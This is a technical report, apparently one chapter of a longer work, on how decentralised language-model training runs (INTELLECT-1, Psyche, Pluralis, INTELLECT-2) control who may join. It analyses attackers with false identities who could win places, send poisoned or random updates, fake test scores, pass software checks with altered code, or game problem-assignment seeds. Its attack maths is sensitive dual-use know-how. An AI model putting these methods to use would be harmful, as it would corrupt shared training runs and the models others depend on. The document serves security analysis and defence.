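Witnesses and ordinary peers still have some power over a run. If too few witnesses submit their proofs, the run leaves training, saves the model and goes back to waiting for members. False identities could cause this by withholding their proofs whenever enough of them happened to be witnesses. Peers can also report another peer to the coordinator when they don't receive its data, and the coordinator removes that peer after enough complaints. An attacker with many identities might use this rule to expel honest participants. Nous does not say how many complaints are needed.

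Random selection alone would not prevent this. An attacker with ten of 30 identities wins a majority on almost one in five committees of five, as calculated in the previous section. Screening helps by keeping the attacker from getting ten identities. One dishonest member on an otherwise honest list might sometimes be chosen as a witness, but it could not outvote the others or submit many complaints.

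### Verification as an open problem

Nous Research intended peers eventually to check one another's training by repeating part of it. It wrote that it had a theoretical model for this but that a practical version was "still an open problem", because two honest peers given the same text do not produce identical results. Computers round numbers during calculation, and the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits. These differences accumulate over billions of operations, so even two chips of the same type may produce different results.

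Psyche's compression adds to the variation. Each peer sends only the most important components of its update, with the position and sign of each. The selection depends slightly on the peer's own copy of the model, and the copies are never exactly the same. The exact comparison of digital fingerprints that Gorbunov and colleagues rely on would therefore wrongly flag honest peers in Psyche as cheating.

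Nous therefore looked for a range within which honest results normally fall. It proposed three ways of measuring how far apart two results are:

- The Jaccard index compares which components the peers selected. If one selects components 2, 5, 7 and 9 and the other selects 2, 5, 7 and 8, they share three out of five, which gives 0.6.
- The Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the differences between the values.
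- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which the two lists differ.

Each of these has an exploitable weakness. For example, rearranging the components can leave the Jaccard index unchanged, and differences in one place may offset differences elsewhere in the total. Nous hoped that combining the measures would make cheating much harder, but choosing the range remains a problem even then. A narrow range penalizes honest peers, and a wide one allows "subtle and consistent influence by attackers". Nous did not know how much damage an attacker could do by staying just inside the range at every step, and said that only experiments could settle it.

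LambdaClass's account says that selected peers "should" recompute others' work and that the measures were still being explored. The introduction to Psyche's documentation describes the system as a way for parties who don't trust one another to train together, but it uses the future tense when it says the system "will ensure" that the model remains consistent.

### Stated reasons and inferred reasons

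Neither operator said outright that it was restricting entry to prevent Sybil attacks. Prime Intellect gave practical reasons for its conditions. It said that INTELLECT-1 "currently" needed servers with eight H100s, that the communication software needed a private network, and that pausing for newcomers kept training stable. It described support for contributors' own hardware as unfinished. It plausibly also wanted to avoid unknown machines, since its software had no defense against a dishonest one. It had a commercial interest as well, because contributors rented their servers through its platform.

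Nous described its testnet as a trial meant to improve coordination and fault tolerance, reduce the number of blockchain transactions, and test the system on different kinds of hardware around the world. It also required machines to deliver their work within a reasonable time. Nous admitted that it could not yet verify training in practice. It did not give this as its reason for screening contributors, but the connection is a strong inference, because a network that can't recognise a harmful update has to rely on the people who send updates. Screening also let Nous choose contributors with enough chips to keep a very large run moving.

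The hardware Nous asked for reflects that second motive. Nous had written that the first Psyche model was small enough to train on one server with eight chips. But when an enthusiast asked on the company's forum whether one home graphics card would be useful (the thread title begins *Doing a new 5090 build what are the odds we get to*), a reply apparently from the team said that it was "onboarding groups with 64 H100s for now" and that smaller contributions would come later. The entry requirement was therefore eight times the number of chips the model needed, perhaps because a few large suppliers are easier to screen and support than many small ones.

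In *Mining Pool Contributions*, a forum discussion from May 2025, users complained that 64 chips was a lot to ask. One explained that machines on the network currently had to be "trusted and approved", and hoped that community-owned machines would be allowed later. A pool for smaller participants had filled up before one user could join.

### Consilience and the runs that followed

The first model planned for Psyche was Consilience, which was to have 40 billion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens. Training it would have taken about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times as many as Covenant-72B later used.

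Nous Research ran Consilience but then changed course. Its post *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever by model and dataset size. The post treats the run mainly as a demonstration that training over the internet was possible, and says Nous is now moving "from provability to performance". It does not give the number of tokens the model had processed by then or its results on standard tests. Because Nous had chosen the machines, its success in keeping them working together also does not show whether the system could withstand attacks.

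Nous next planned to run several smaller experiments at the same time, varying the mixture of training text to find a good one for future models. It also planned to use Psyche to train a version of Hermes 4 on top of Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance. After changes to its software, Psyche could adapt existing models as well as train new ones from scratch, and Nous expected to add reinforcement learning.

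Nous described these runs as taking place in the open, with the Solana programs coordinating them and "no human intermediary". That may be accurate for the daily operation of a run, since the coordinator can start an epoch, assign text and pick witnesses without human approval. But Nous had announced that it would screen participants for the testnet, and the post doesn't mention ending that screening, so people may still have decided who could take part.

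Nous has published little about the permissionless network it promised. Its three posts about Psyche give no date for it, and *The Next Phase of Psyche* does not mention it. On Nous Research's forum, threads recognisably about Psyche had no activity after October 2025, though members were still writing on other subjects in January 2026. The forum's inactivity is weak evidence, because Nous could have announced a change elsewhere. Still, Psyche is documented only as a network that approved its participants, and its early promise of openness is not evidence that an open version withstood attack.

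### Two lists compared

The two operators kept control of entry by different means, which affects who could change the membership and what outsiders could see of it.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche's testnet |
|---|---|---|
| Documented way in | Rent a server on Prime Intellect's platform | Apply to Nous and pass its screening |
| Where the membership is recorded | In a private network | In the coordinator on Solana |
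| Who could change it | Presumably Prime Intellect | Nous did the screening; its posts don't identify the account that adds keys |
| Hardware for one contributor | 8 H100s | 64 H100s in the early phase |
| What gets a peer removed | Six seconds of silence | Enough complaints from other peers |
| Check on the quality of training | None described | None in practical use; witnesses confirm only that results arrived |

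Psyche's membership list is stored on a blockchain, so if the operator's own computers failed, the coordinator would still have the list and could start the next epoch without the company. INTELLECT-1, by contrast, depended on a network account and a shared record that somebody had to maintain. But Psyche's blockchain record preserves only the existing membership. If the people who approve newcomers disappear, the run will shrink as peers leave. Once it falls below the minimum number, it will wait for more members, but nobody will be able to admit them.

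A permanent public record also lets outsiders count the participants and see when they join, but it gives them little evidence of whether the participants are independent of one another. A Solana address identifies its owner no better than a nickname in INTELLECT-1's acknowledgements, unless the operator publishes the names of the organisations behind the keys.

### What approval prevents

Approval makes an attacker's free keys useless by themselves. On INTELLECT-1's rental route, Prime Intellect's own platform supplied the server behind each place, so one machine couldn't pretend to be five. To control a third of the average against 13 honest peers, an attacker would have needed seven servers with 56 H100s in total. Each place required a server, but one person could hold several places. Nothing in the instructions prevented a rich customer from renting all seven servers, and using several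 accounts would have made the purchases less conspicuous.

Nous's screening could do more, since a reviewer can check whether two applications come from the same owner. But the protection depends on how many false applicants the reviewers catch. If they catch nine in ten, an attacker who submits 70 applications can still expect to get seven accepted. Seventy unfamiliar applicants would probably arouse suspicion in a run with 30 contributors, but they might pass for ordinary growth in a run with 10,000.

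Operators of private blockchains use the same principle, called proof of authority. According to Avalanche's *Permissioned L1s Review*, one account decides who may help to run the network, which relies on "real-world identity and reputation" for protection. A company that supplies servers under its own name could lose customers if it sabotages a training run, and its victims know whom to sue. A pseudonymous sponsor can also have a reputation, perhaps from years of activity under the same name, but can abandon it more easily. Approving pseudonyms therefore gives the operator less protection than approving known firms, even when both appear on the same list.

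Controlling entry also allows a simpler run. Prime Intellect could pause training for each newcomer and average updates in a ring because it expected few arrivals and no deliberate sabotage. Nous could train a model of 40 billion parameters before it had solved verification. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a small project that is mainly testing whether its software works. It is less reasonable if the operator later opens the same software to strangers, because the software will still contain shortcuts that were safe only with screening.

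### What approval leaves open

An approved contributor can turn dishonest, or an attacker can take over its machines. Psyche's peers hold their own private keys, and anyone who copies one can act as the approved participant. The attacker's signatures will pass the coordinator's checks, and the witnesses will record results arriving on time. To remove the attacker, someone must notice the harm, trace it to the right key and have the power to take that key off the list. A peer that poisons a tiny part of its training text may cause no visible harm during the run.

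Attackers can also target the operator's own account. If one key controls admission, whoever steals it can approve any number of false identities. Avalanche notes that private blockchains can give this power to an account that needs signatures from several people. The same arrangement would suit a training run, but neither Prime Intellect nor Nous has described using it.

Operator approval also excludes honest contributors. The owner of one good graphics card could not join INTELLECT-1 with it or take part directly in the early Psyche run. This was partly for technical reasons, since a home card cannot do the work of an eight-chip server and slow machines hold up the rest. But owners of suitable servers also had to wait for Prime Intellect to support their hardware, and smaller groups with one or two servers had to wait for Nous to lower its minimum. Both companies presented open training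 as a way to take AI development out of the hands of a few corporations, but they were still gatekeepers while they decided who could contribute. Their projects were much smaller, however, and their code was published.

The work of approval also grows with the number of contributors. New peers joined INTELLECT-1 every few days, so one person could easily have checked each of them. In Pluralis-8B, peers joined 669 times in forty days, or about 17 times a day, at all hours. An operator could approve each contributor once and let its machines come and go afterwards, but a run with tens of thousands of contributors would need a large staff to check them. Prime Intellect compared the potential of open training with Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, without anyone approving participants individually.

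Gensyn is building a network for machine learning on other people's computers. Its founders avoided a whitelist because, as one of them said in Metacast's podcast interview *Ben Fielding & Harry Grieve*, enrolling providers centrally leads to an "administrative" limit on growth. They looked instead for a way to verify strangers' calculations, but they still needed an authority to decide who was right when two parties disagreed about a result.

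## Free accounts and limits on joining in the Pluralis runs

Pluralis Research, a company that trains language models on other people's graphics cards, also avoided enrolling contributors by hand. It asked newcomers to its runs for a free account on Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models. Its server, the Authorizer, then accepted or refused each machine by preset rules.

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three such runs. Node0-7.5B processed 36.6 billion tokens in September 2025. Pluralis-8B, which began in May 2026, processed more than ten times as many and is the best documented. Pluralis-13B processed 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026, mainly to test new ways for peers to find one another and pass on results. The two later runs used Agora. The details below come from Pluralis-8B unless another run is named.

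### Accounts and keys

A contributor first creates a Hugging Face token, a string of characters that shows who owns the account. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, Agora uses the token only to identify the contributor. Pluralis' *Agora Client*, a guide for beginners, tells readers to sign up with Hugging Face and verify an email address. An attacker therefore needs only another working email address to create another account.

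On first use, Agora's software also generates a key file for each graphics card, and the Authorizer ties that key to the account and refuses it under any other. Pluralis' *node0*, the instructions for the 2025 run, tells users who are refused to delete the key file and try again. The rule stops a machine's record from moving between accounts, but someone with ten accounts only has to generate ten keys.

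For security, Avraham and colleagues want every machine to identify itself so that the operator can bar a machine that misbehaves, or every machine under the same account. An honest contributor who is barred loses a record of past work, while an attacker with spare accounts loses only an email address and some time.

Pluralis also limits how many peers one account may run at once. Pluralis' *Requirements* sets the limit at two, and Pluralis' *Advanced* sets it at five. Both pages say the company may relax the limit during the run, so five may be the later figure. Neither page gives a reason for the limit. It keeps an ordinary contributor from taking too many places, but an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. The run had 60 places for contributors, so 30 accounts could fill it at two peers each, or 12 accounts at five.

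The limit may have spread places among more people. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin reports that Node0 had 303 active participants and more than 1,700 graphics cards, or over five cards each. In Pluralis-8B, 176 operators ran 330 machines, fewer than two each. The shortage of places could also explain much of the difference. Avraham and colleagues write that they don't personally know many of the 176, so we can't tell from that figure how many separate people took part.

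### Checks on software and hardware

The Authorizer checks that a newcomer runs an unmodified copy of Agora's software, to keep out peers that would corrupt the training. In Node0, contributors who had changed the code got a "Verification failed" message and had to go back to a clean copy.

Snewin calls the Node0 check "a weak form of verification". The server relies on what a contributor's computer sends, and the owner controls that computer. A modified program could, for example, keep a clean copy of the software and calculate its answers from that. Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running, which is much harder to fake, but Avraham and colleagues do not describe using this. An attacker who finds a way to pass the check can reuse the method under every account.

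Pluralis sets hardware requirements for stability, because a slow peer holds back the others. Each peer needs a 24 GB graphics card, 80 GB of RAM and a download speed of 200 Mbps. Pluralis-8B also accepted only consumer and workstation cards and one data-centre model, the L40S, because Pluralis wanted to show that the system could work without large data-centre chips.

These requirements make each identity harder to create, but the Authorizer checks newcomers as they arrive, so one machine could pass several times, as Douceur warned. The largest card in the run, the RTX PRO 6000, has 96 gigabytes of memory, four times the minimum. It could plausibly run four peers slowly, and the paper describes no check for peers that share a card.

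The four peers should gain little weight in the average, because Agora weights each peer by the number of text samples it has processed since the last round, but in the published procedure each peer counts its own samples. The four peers would also occupy four of the 60 places, whatever their weight.

### The delay limit

The Authorizer also refuses machines whose messages take more than 80 milliseconds to travel to Pluralis' machines and back. In the company's simulations, longer delays reduced the amount of text the system could process. This is another stability rule, and it effectively requires machines to be in North America. Unlike the software check, it is hard to cheat, because a distant machine can't make its signals arrive sooner.

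An attacker can get around the location rule by renting a machine in an allowed region. *Agora Client* shows people who have never used a cloud service how to rent a suitable card in the United States, Canada or Mexico. The rule mostly excludes honest people elsewhere who already own a suitable card.

### Competing for 60 places

Pluralis-8B filled its 60 places within two days of opening to the public. The limit protected the averaging, since more peers mean more connections that can fail and more copies of the model that can drift apart. Once the run was full, the Authorizer refused newcomers and kept no waiting list, so their software retried the request.

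Avraham and colleagues counted 3,334,054 requests to join from 612 internet addresses, and 99.98% of the requests failed. Most arrived when the run was full. Only 208 addresses ever got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours, and the slowest tenth waited two days or more. About one in five got in at the first attempt.

Without a waiting list, an open place goes to whoever asks next, which favours people with many accounts. If w honest machines and k fake ones ask equally often, the attacker's chance of getting the next place is k / (w + k). With ten of each, the attacker should get half of the places that open up.

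Once Pluralis-8B was full, peers left about 18 times a day. Suppose an attacker wins half the free places and never gives one up. Each day about 30% of the places still held by honest contributors change hands, and the attacker takes half of these, or 15%. After t days it holds about

60 × (1 − e^(−0.15t))

places. That makes 20 places in under three days and 30 in less than five. The calculation assumes that honest contributors leave at a steady rate and that Pluralis doesn't notice. The attacker also needs enough hardware to keep the places it wins. But a waiting list would not solve the problem by itself, because an attacker could put every false account on the list.

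Agora queues newcomers only when a run has room, limiting how many enter at a time. Peers find one another through a shared directory spread across their own machines, and each arrival forces the directory to reorganise. When contributors first entered Pluralis-8B, directory operations on Pluralis' machines took nine to ten times as long as before. The queue keeps a burst of fifty arrivals from slowing the directory further, whether they come from fifty people or one, but it only delays an attacker who is willing to enter gradually.

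While waiting, the newcomer downloads its part of the model from cloud storage. The other peers do not have to stop for this, whereas in INTELLECT-1 they did. The Authorizer assigns the part, favouring stages that are short of machines. This balances the run and prevents an attacker from putting all its peers into one stage to dominate that stage's average.

An admitted peer receives a credential, a short signed message from the Authorizer stating the peer's public key and an expiry date. Other peers can check the credential without contacting the server, which keeps out machines that try to bypass the Authorizer. Pluralis can remove a peer by refusing to renew its credential, but someone with twenty accounts can get twenty valid credentials.

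### Two phases with no weight

While a newcomer downloads its part of the model, the other peers keep training, so averaging in its outdated parameters would undo some of their progress. Agora therefore brings newcomers up to date in two phases and gives their parameters no weight in the average until both are complete.

In the 400-step first phase, the newcomer receives averaged parameters and does no training. Peers average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so 400 steps cover each parameter once. In the 100-step second phase, the newcomer processes real text, but its contribution still has no weight while its optimizer builds up the running averages of past updates that it uses to choose the size of each adjustment. A step took about 50 seconds, so the two phases lasted roughly seven hours.

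Pluralis built the phases to keep training stable, and they worked, since the paper reports no jumps in the training error as newcomers became full members. They also delay attackers, because a barred participant who returns under a new account must wait another seven hours before its parameters count. But twenty false peers can wait out those seven hours at the same time. Nobody checks the quality of a newcomer's work during the phases. A peer that fails two out of three averaging rounds has to leave, but this tests its connection rather than its work.

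The first phase also lets someone occupy a place while doing almost no computing. Pluralis awards points for contributions and publishes a ranking. Points for being present start in the first phase, and points for computing start in the second. A person could collect presence points for over five hours, leave, and return under another account. Some people evidently saw the runs as a source of rewards. *Pluralis node*, a guide from OctaSpace, a marketplace for rented graphics cards, lists Node0 under "mining" and explains how to "begin farming pluralis".

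Node0 accidentally gave newcomers an advantage. Pluralis runs programs called trainers, which send each text sample through the stages of the model and choose the peer that handles it at each stage. In Node0, the trainers at first put new peers at the front of the line to measure their speed. Slow machines that repeatedly joined and left kept taking work from faster ones, which slowed the whole run. An attacker with a supply of new identities could have caused the same slowdown deliberately. Pluralis fixed the problem by starting newcomers at the back of the line.

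### What an admitted attacker can still do

Pluralis-8B limited contributors' power in several ways. They could join only the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself. Someone collecting parts of the model under many identities could get at most 20 of its 32 layers. Avraham and colleagues' public dashboard for the run listed all the trainers as Pluralis' own. Contributors therefore never chose the training text and could not add poisoned documents to it, which a peer in Covenant-72B might do.

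Pluralis' machines also did all the averaging. Contributors sent in their values and received the result, so none of them could alter what another peer had sent, as a dishonest peer in INTELLECT-1's ring could. Pluralis did this for reliability, because a contributor that disappeared halfway through would otherwise have spoiled part of the average for everyone.

Contributors could also influence the model through the results they sent to other stages. Each sample passes through one peer per stage. Later stages build on that peer's output, and earlier stages learn from the corrections it sends back. A false result at one stage can therefore affect training at all the others, even during the second joining phase, when the newcomer's own parameters have no weight.

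A few peers can process many samples this way. Each middle stage had about 16 peers, four of them run by Pluralis. If all peers were equally fast and an attacker controlled f of the 16 in each stage, the share of samples passing through at least one of the attacker's peers would be 1 − (1 − f/16)⁵.

| Places the attacker holds | Accounts needed (two peers each) | Accounts needed (five peers each) | Weight in each middle stage's average | Samples that pass through its peers |
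|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 13% | 49% |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 25% | 76% |
| 60 | 30 | 12 | 75% | 99.9% |

An attacker with five places could interfere with more than a quarter of the samples, and under the higher limit it would need only one account. It might reach even more by returning random numbers, because that can be faster than doing the calculation and trainers send more work to peers that answer quickly.

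The damage this would cause is uncertain. Avraham and colleagues tested machines that were slow, dropped out or failed to finish averaging, but not machines that returned false results on purpose. Random numbers might increase the training error enough for Pluralis to notice, while small, consistent changes would be harder to see.

Pluralis's tests suggest how an attacker could slow a run down. Training of a smaller model suffered when fewer than about 85% of the peers completed the averaging. Three peers that never completed it would bring participation in a 16-peer stage down to 81%. Agora has a rule for removing such peers, but the contributor's own copy of the software applies it, so an attacker could delete the rule. Pluralis would then have to notice the peers and refuse to renew their credentials.

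### The claim of trustless participation

Avraham and colleagues write that the Authorizer checks the software "to enable trustless participation", which would mean that contributors can work together without trusting one another. The *Overview* page of Pluralis' documentation for Agora describes defence against peers who join to disrupt training as a known requirement that is "not yet implemented".

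The documentation describes the system more accurately. The software check is easy to evade in principle, and the system does not verify that an admitted peer's results are correct. According to the paper, Pluralis has no direct way to see whether a contributor's machine is doing its assigned work. Snewin expected later versions to add verification of each stage and averaging methods that tolerate dishonest peers.

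Participants also had to trust Pluralis, which ran the Authorizer, could change its requirements during the run, and held the only key that could sign credentials. The Authorizer is the kind of central authority that Douceur's result requires, but it certifies accounts, and nobody has established that the accounts belong to different people.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Early in the public run, the dashboard showed its share as 92%. Later, in a stable period, the machines had a combined capacity of 39,749 trillion operations per second. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, whose 24 machines provided 12,091 of this, or 30%. It also had four machines in each of the five middle stages. If these were as powerful as the other 24, which averaged about 504 each, its total share was about 56%.

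More than half of the computing power therefore probably came from machines that needed no outside admission. The run shows that Pluralis could keep training while strangers joined and left, but it is weaker evidence that a run could depend mostly on strangers. Pluralis-13B was less centrally controlled because peers passed their results directly to one another instead of through Pluralis' trainers. This removed a bottleneck, but also a point where the operator could have inspected the results.

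### RL Swarm and CrowdGPT

Gensyn's RL Swarm, which opened in 2025, also let people in with a free login. Each participant's machine trains its own small model by reinforcement learning and learns from other machines' answers. The machines don't average their work into a shared model that an attacker could take over, so extra identities are more useful for collecting rewards or filling the exchange with bad answers.

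Logging in with an email address created an account on Gensyn's test blockchain. Each participating machine generated its own key, which the software registered under that account. If someone used the same email on several machines, all of them would appear under one owner. This grouping was voluntary, since anyone could use several email addresses to look like several people.

Volunteers wrote guides and installation scripts that reduced the setup to a few commands, including a way to reach the login page from a rented server. People often make such tools for test networks that they expect to pay rewards later, so some participants probably ran several machines to earn more, though the scripts don't show how many did.

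CrowdGPT is a volunteer project that plans to train a model of about 657 million parameters on its participants' machines. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, the description published with the untrained model in 2026, gives a checksum for each download, a digital fingerprint that participants can recalculate to confirm that the file is complete and unaltered. The checksums protect participants against tampered files and ensure that they all start from the same parameters, but do not protect the project against harm by participants. The description sets no conditions for joining, such as an account, a deposit or minimum hardware.

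### The price of a false account

Operators could make accounts harder to get by requiring a phone number, but sellers with large stocks of numbers already pass on the codes that websites send by text message, for a fee. The University of Cambridge's Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these fees across hundreds of platforms. When it launched in December 2025, the average fee was about $0.25 in the United States, less in Britain, and nearly $5 in Japan.

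The 30 accounts needed to fill Pluralis-8B at two peers each would cost about $8 at the American price and about $150 at the Japanese price. Both are tiny compared with the cost of running 60 graphics cards for weeks, so a phone check would hardly affect a determined attacker. It might deter someone who wanted a few extra places on a ranking, and it would make replacing a banned account a little more expensive.

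### Proof of personhood

An operator who wants to limit people instead of accounts needs evidence that each account belongs to a different person. Proof-of-personhood systems try to provide this by giving every person exactly one credential, ideally without revealing who the person is.

An official can issue such credentials after checking identity documents. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, photographs people's irises with a special device and refuses anyone whose iris is already registered. Participants can also each receive one credential at meetings held everywhere at the same time. Nobody can attend two of these meetings, which meets Douceur's condition that all the tests happen simultaneously.

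A credential holder could join a training run without giving their name. Suppose each credential contains a secret number. The contributor's software combines that number with the name of the run and applies a one-way function, which always gives the same output for the same input but can't practically be reversed. The output is the contributor's identity in that run. The software also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing which one. A person who returns to the same run gets the same identity, but their identity in another run looks unrelated.

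In Pluralis-8B, this would have made the peer limit apply to each person. At two peers each, filling the 60 places would have taken 30 people, and one person with 30 email addresses would have had two places. Bans would also have lasted, because a new Hugging Face account would not have given a banned person a new identity. The attacker in the table above could still have got five places, but would have needed three people.

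Those people need not be attackers themselves. Someone can lend or sell a credential, and the proof will still be valid. A credential also contains no information about the machine behind it, so the operator would still have to check the machine's work. An honest contributor with twenty graphics cards would face the same limit as a dishonest one, and the run would lose computing power.

The privacy risks depend on the method. With document checks, someone holds a record of who took part. Iris scans use a feature that people can't change if the data leaks, and authorities in Kenya and Spain, among others, have ordered World to stop scanning. Even a well-designed zero-knowledge proof protects the contributor's privacy only from the training run, because the issuer has already seen the document or the eye.

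Access is also a problem, because some people have no accepted documents and others live far from a scanner or a meeting. A contributor who owns a suitable card can join Pluralis in a few minutes with an email address, if there is a free place. Many of the 176 operators of Pluralis-8B took part without telling the company who they were, and some might have stayed away if the run had asked for proof.

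## Deposits and penalties in INTELLECT-2

An operator can require a deposit instead of collecting identity documents or iris scans. Contributors lock up a stake for each identity before it may work, and the stake is slashed if a check finds false work. Prime Intellect built such a system into INTELLECT-2 in 2025. The stake is meant to make cheating unprofitable and to make false identities cost money, but it is much better at discouraging cheating.

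### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a task pays a contributor r, and doing it honestly costs c in electricity and hardware. A cheat submits made-up results at no cost. With probability p a check catches the cheat, who then receives nothing and loses the stake S. An honest contributor earns r − c per task, while the cheat earns (1 − p)r − pS on average. Honesty pays at least as well if

r − c ≥ (1 − p)r − pS

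which rearranges to

S ≥ c/p − r

If a task costs $2 to do (c) and pays $2.20 (r), and false work is caught 5% of the time (p), the stake must be at least $37.80. Because most false work gets through, a cheat who continues until caught will submit 20 tasks on average and be paid $41.80 for 19 of them. An honest contributor would earn $4 after costs from 20 tasks, and the stake has to take away the difference.

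Some attackers also want to damage the model, perhaps because they work for a competitor. If each piece of false work that gets through is worth an extra g to the attacker, the stake must rise by g(1 − p)/p. For g = $50 and p = 5%, the increase is $950, which brings the stake to $987.80.

| Chance of catching false work | Stake needed against laziness | Stake needed against sabotage worth $50 a task |
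|---|---|---|
| 1% | $197.80 | $5,147.80 |
| 5% | $37.80 | $987.80 |
| 25% | $5.80 | $155.80 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $51.80 |
| 100% | None | None |

An operator can therefore save contributors money by checking more work. The operator sets r and can estimate c, but it can only guess g, so it can't be sure that a stake is large enough to stop a saboteur. The value of p also depends on the kind of cheating. If the checks can't detect a particular trick, p is zero for that trick and no stake is large enough to deter it.

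### One deposit for each identity

An attacker with k identities has to lock up kS, where S is the deposit for each identity. Twenty identities at $37.80 each require $756. If no check catches them, the attacker gets the full deposit back and loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 10% a year, that is $2.90 for two weeks. The deposits therefore keep out attackers who can't raise the money, but cost the others very little if they aren't caught.

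Using more identities doesn't make lazy cheating profitable, since each false task carries the same expected loss under any name. It does reduce what an attacker loses when a check catches one identity. Someone with the whole $756 behind one identity could lose all of it, but if the money is split evenly across twenty, the attacker loses $37.80 and the other nineteen identities keep working.

The operator could remove this advantage by linking the penalties, so that an attacker caught using one identity loses all twenty deposits. But the operator would have to know which identities belong to the same attacker, and if it knew that, it could have refused to admit them. Ethereum, a blockchain secured by deposits, partly links penalties by raising them when many validators misbehave at around the same time. The same rule in a training run would also punish honest contributors whose shared software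 had a bug.

Sharing slashed money among participants can return some of it to an attacker. *A Proof of Useful Work for Artificial Intelligence on the Blockchain* (Lihu, Du and colleagues, 2020) proposed a system for training models in which participants buy tickets with a deposit and the honest ones share whatever the dishonest ones lose. If an attacker's undetected identities made up a third of those sharing equally, the attacker would get back a third of each penalty it paid. Destroying the slashed money would avoid this.

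### A worker's way into INTELLECT-2

Outside workers in INTELLECT-2 only supplied answers to a trusted training cluster, so splitting one machine across five identities would not have increased its influence. False identities could still have helped an attacker return after a ban or limit the loss from a penalty.

Prime Intellect's *Deploy Worker on Your Own GPUs* shows each step of joining, with the messages that the worker software printed:

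1. The software measured the machine's graphics cards, memory, storage and connection speed, and looked for missing programs.
2. It asked the contributor to approve a stake of 200 tokens, the network's own digital coins.
3. It registered the contributor on a blockchain.
4. It reported that the contributor was not yet on the whitelist, and tried again every ten seconds until that changed.
5. It added the machine to the blockchain record and waited for a validator to approve it.
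6. It waited for an invitation from the orchestrator, the operator's server that hands out tasks, and then began work.

The orchestrator regularly looked for newly registered machines and invited them, so any screening of contributors must have happened earlier, at the whitelist or when the contributor signed up. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that workers waited for an invitation so that they didn't need to know the orchestrator's address in advance, which made it harder to flood that server with requests.

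### What the free tokens could deter

Prime Intellect gave contributors their 200 tokens during onboarding, so a contributor who lost the deposit lost nothing they had paid for. It also told them that they could "safely approve" the stake. If the tokens were worthless, S = 0 and the condition becomes p ≥ c/r. With the costs and rewards used above, validators would have had to catch at least 91% of false work.

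The tokens might have deterred cheating by people who expected them to become valuable later, but it's unclear whether cheaters would have lost them. Jaghouar and colleagues write that a rejected file led to slashing and eviction, while the guide warns that "contributions may be slashed", and "contributions" could mean the contributor's score on the public dashboard. A volunteer competing for a high place on that dashboard may have cared more about the score than about the tokens.

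The tokens did limit false identities, but more as an admission requirement than as a deposit. Although an attacker could generate keys for free, each key needed 200 tokens from Prime Intellect to register. Unless people could transfer tokens to one another, the attacker had to go through onboarding again for each identity.

The whitelist gave the operator another chance to refuse someone. The guide doesn't explain who decided or on what grounds. In its example, the software was admitted after five refusals in about a minute, so approval was probably automatic or someone had already decided during onboarding. Automatic approval would have slowed an attacker only a little.

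Prime Intellect had promised more open admission than a whitelist implies. Its *Distributed Training in the Inference-Time-Compute Paradigm* (2025) invited everyone to contribute "permissionlessly", and in February Prime Intellect (2025) announced "fully permissionless compute contributions" for INTELLECT-2. At the launch in April, Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that "anyone can permissionlessly contribute". Admission was permissionless in the strict sense only if everyone who met published conditions got onto the whitelist.

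The acknowledgments in the paper on the finished run list 18 contributors, most by online handle. Two of the handles closely resemble authors' names. The list may be incomplete, but if these 18 contributors supplied most of the more than 800 machines, they ran dozens each on average. In that case, a limit of a few machines per person, like the one in the Pluralis runs, would have excluded much of INTELLECT-2's computing power.

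### The checks behind the penalty

A stake deters only the cheating that validators can find. To find it, INTELLECT-2 relied mainly on a method called TOPLOC. Before a language model chooses each token, it computes a long list of numbers called the final hidden state. The worker's software recorded a compact fingerprint of these numbers every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran the finished answer through the same model and compared the results. Checking took as little as a hundredth of the time that generation did, because a validator can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time.

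The fingerprints tolerate the small rounding differences between chips, which had kept Nous Research from verifying training in Psyche. They still reveal a worker that ran an altered model or a less precise copy. Recording the fingerprints slowed workers by about 1%.

Validators checked a random sample of the files, and workers couldn't know which ones. Jaghouar and colleagues don't give the sampled fraction, so readers can't calculate the stake that the run needed. At the best checking speed, checking every file would have used only about 1% as much computing as generating the answers. This would have made p close to 1 for any cheating that TOPLOC can detect, so the run would hardly have needed a stake.

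Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), which introduced an improved version of TOPLOC, acknowledged that the original could not tell whether a worker had fed in text from somewhere else. A worker could have run an old answer through the current model, as quickly as a validator checks one, and recorded genuine fingerprints. INTELLECT-2's validators partly defended against this by also checking the probability the model assigned to each token, because text from a smaller model contains many tokens to which the larger one assigns low probability. That check would probably have been weaker against text from a very similar model.

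Scoring had a more serious gap. Workers ran the automatic tests on their own machines and reported whether each answer was right. Validators confirmed that the reported values were within the allowed range, but Jaghouar and colleagues list no check that repeated the tests. A worker could have reported a 1 for a wrong answer, and the cluster would then have trained the model to give more answers like it. If nobody reran the tests, p was zero for this kind of sabotage.

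### Addresses and the choice of problems

Workers also had a reason to pick easy problems, or ones they had already answered. To prevent this, the software chose each file's problems from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same "random" selection:

seed = address × step + number of files already submitted in that step

The worker's blockchain address is read as a number. If that number were 7, the worker's first file in step 10 would use seed 70 and the next would use 71. A validator could repeat the calculation to check whether the worker had answered the right problems.

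An attacker who can create addresses for free can search for ones whose assigned problems the attacker has already answered. The problems were public and the step numbers were predictable, so an attacker could have worked out in advance what each address would receive. If the attacker had stored answers to a tenth of the 285,000 problems and each file contained four problems, about one address in 10,000 would get only stored problems in a given step, or about a hundred in a million addresses.

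An address stays lucky for only one step, because the next step changes the seed. Only one address in 100 million would be lucky twice in a row. To have a lucky address at every step, an attacker would need a steady supply of newly admitted addresses or a large stock of admitted ones. INTELLECT-2's token handout and whitelist made both harder to get. Open registration with free addresses would have weakened the rule considerably.

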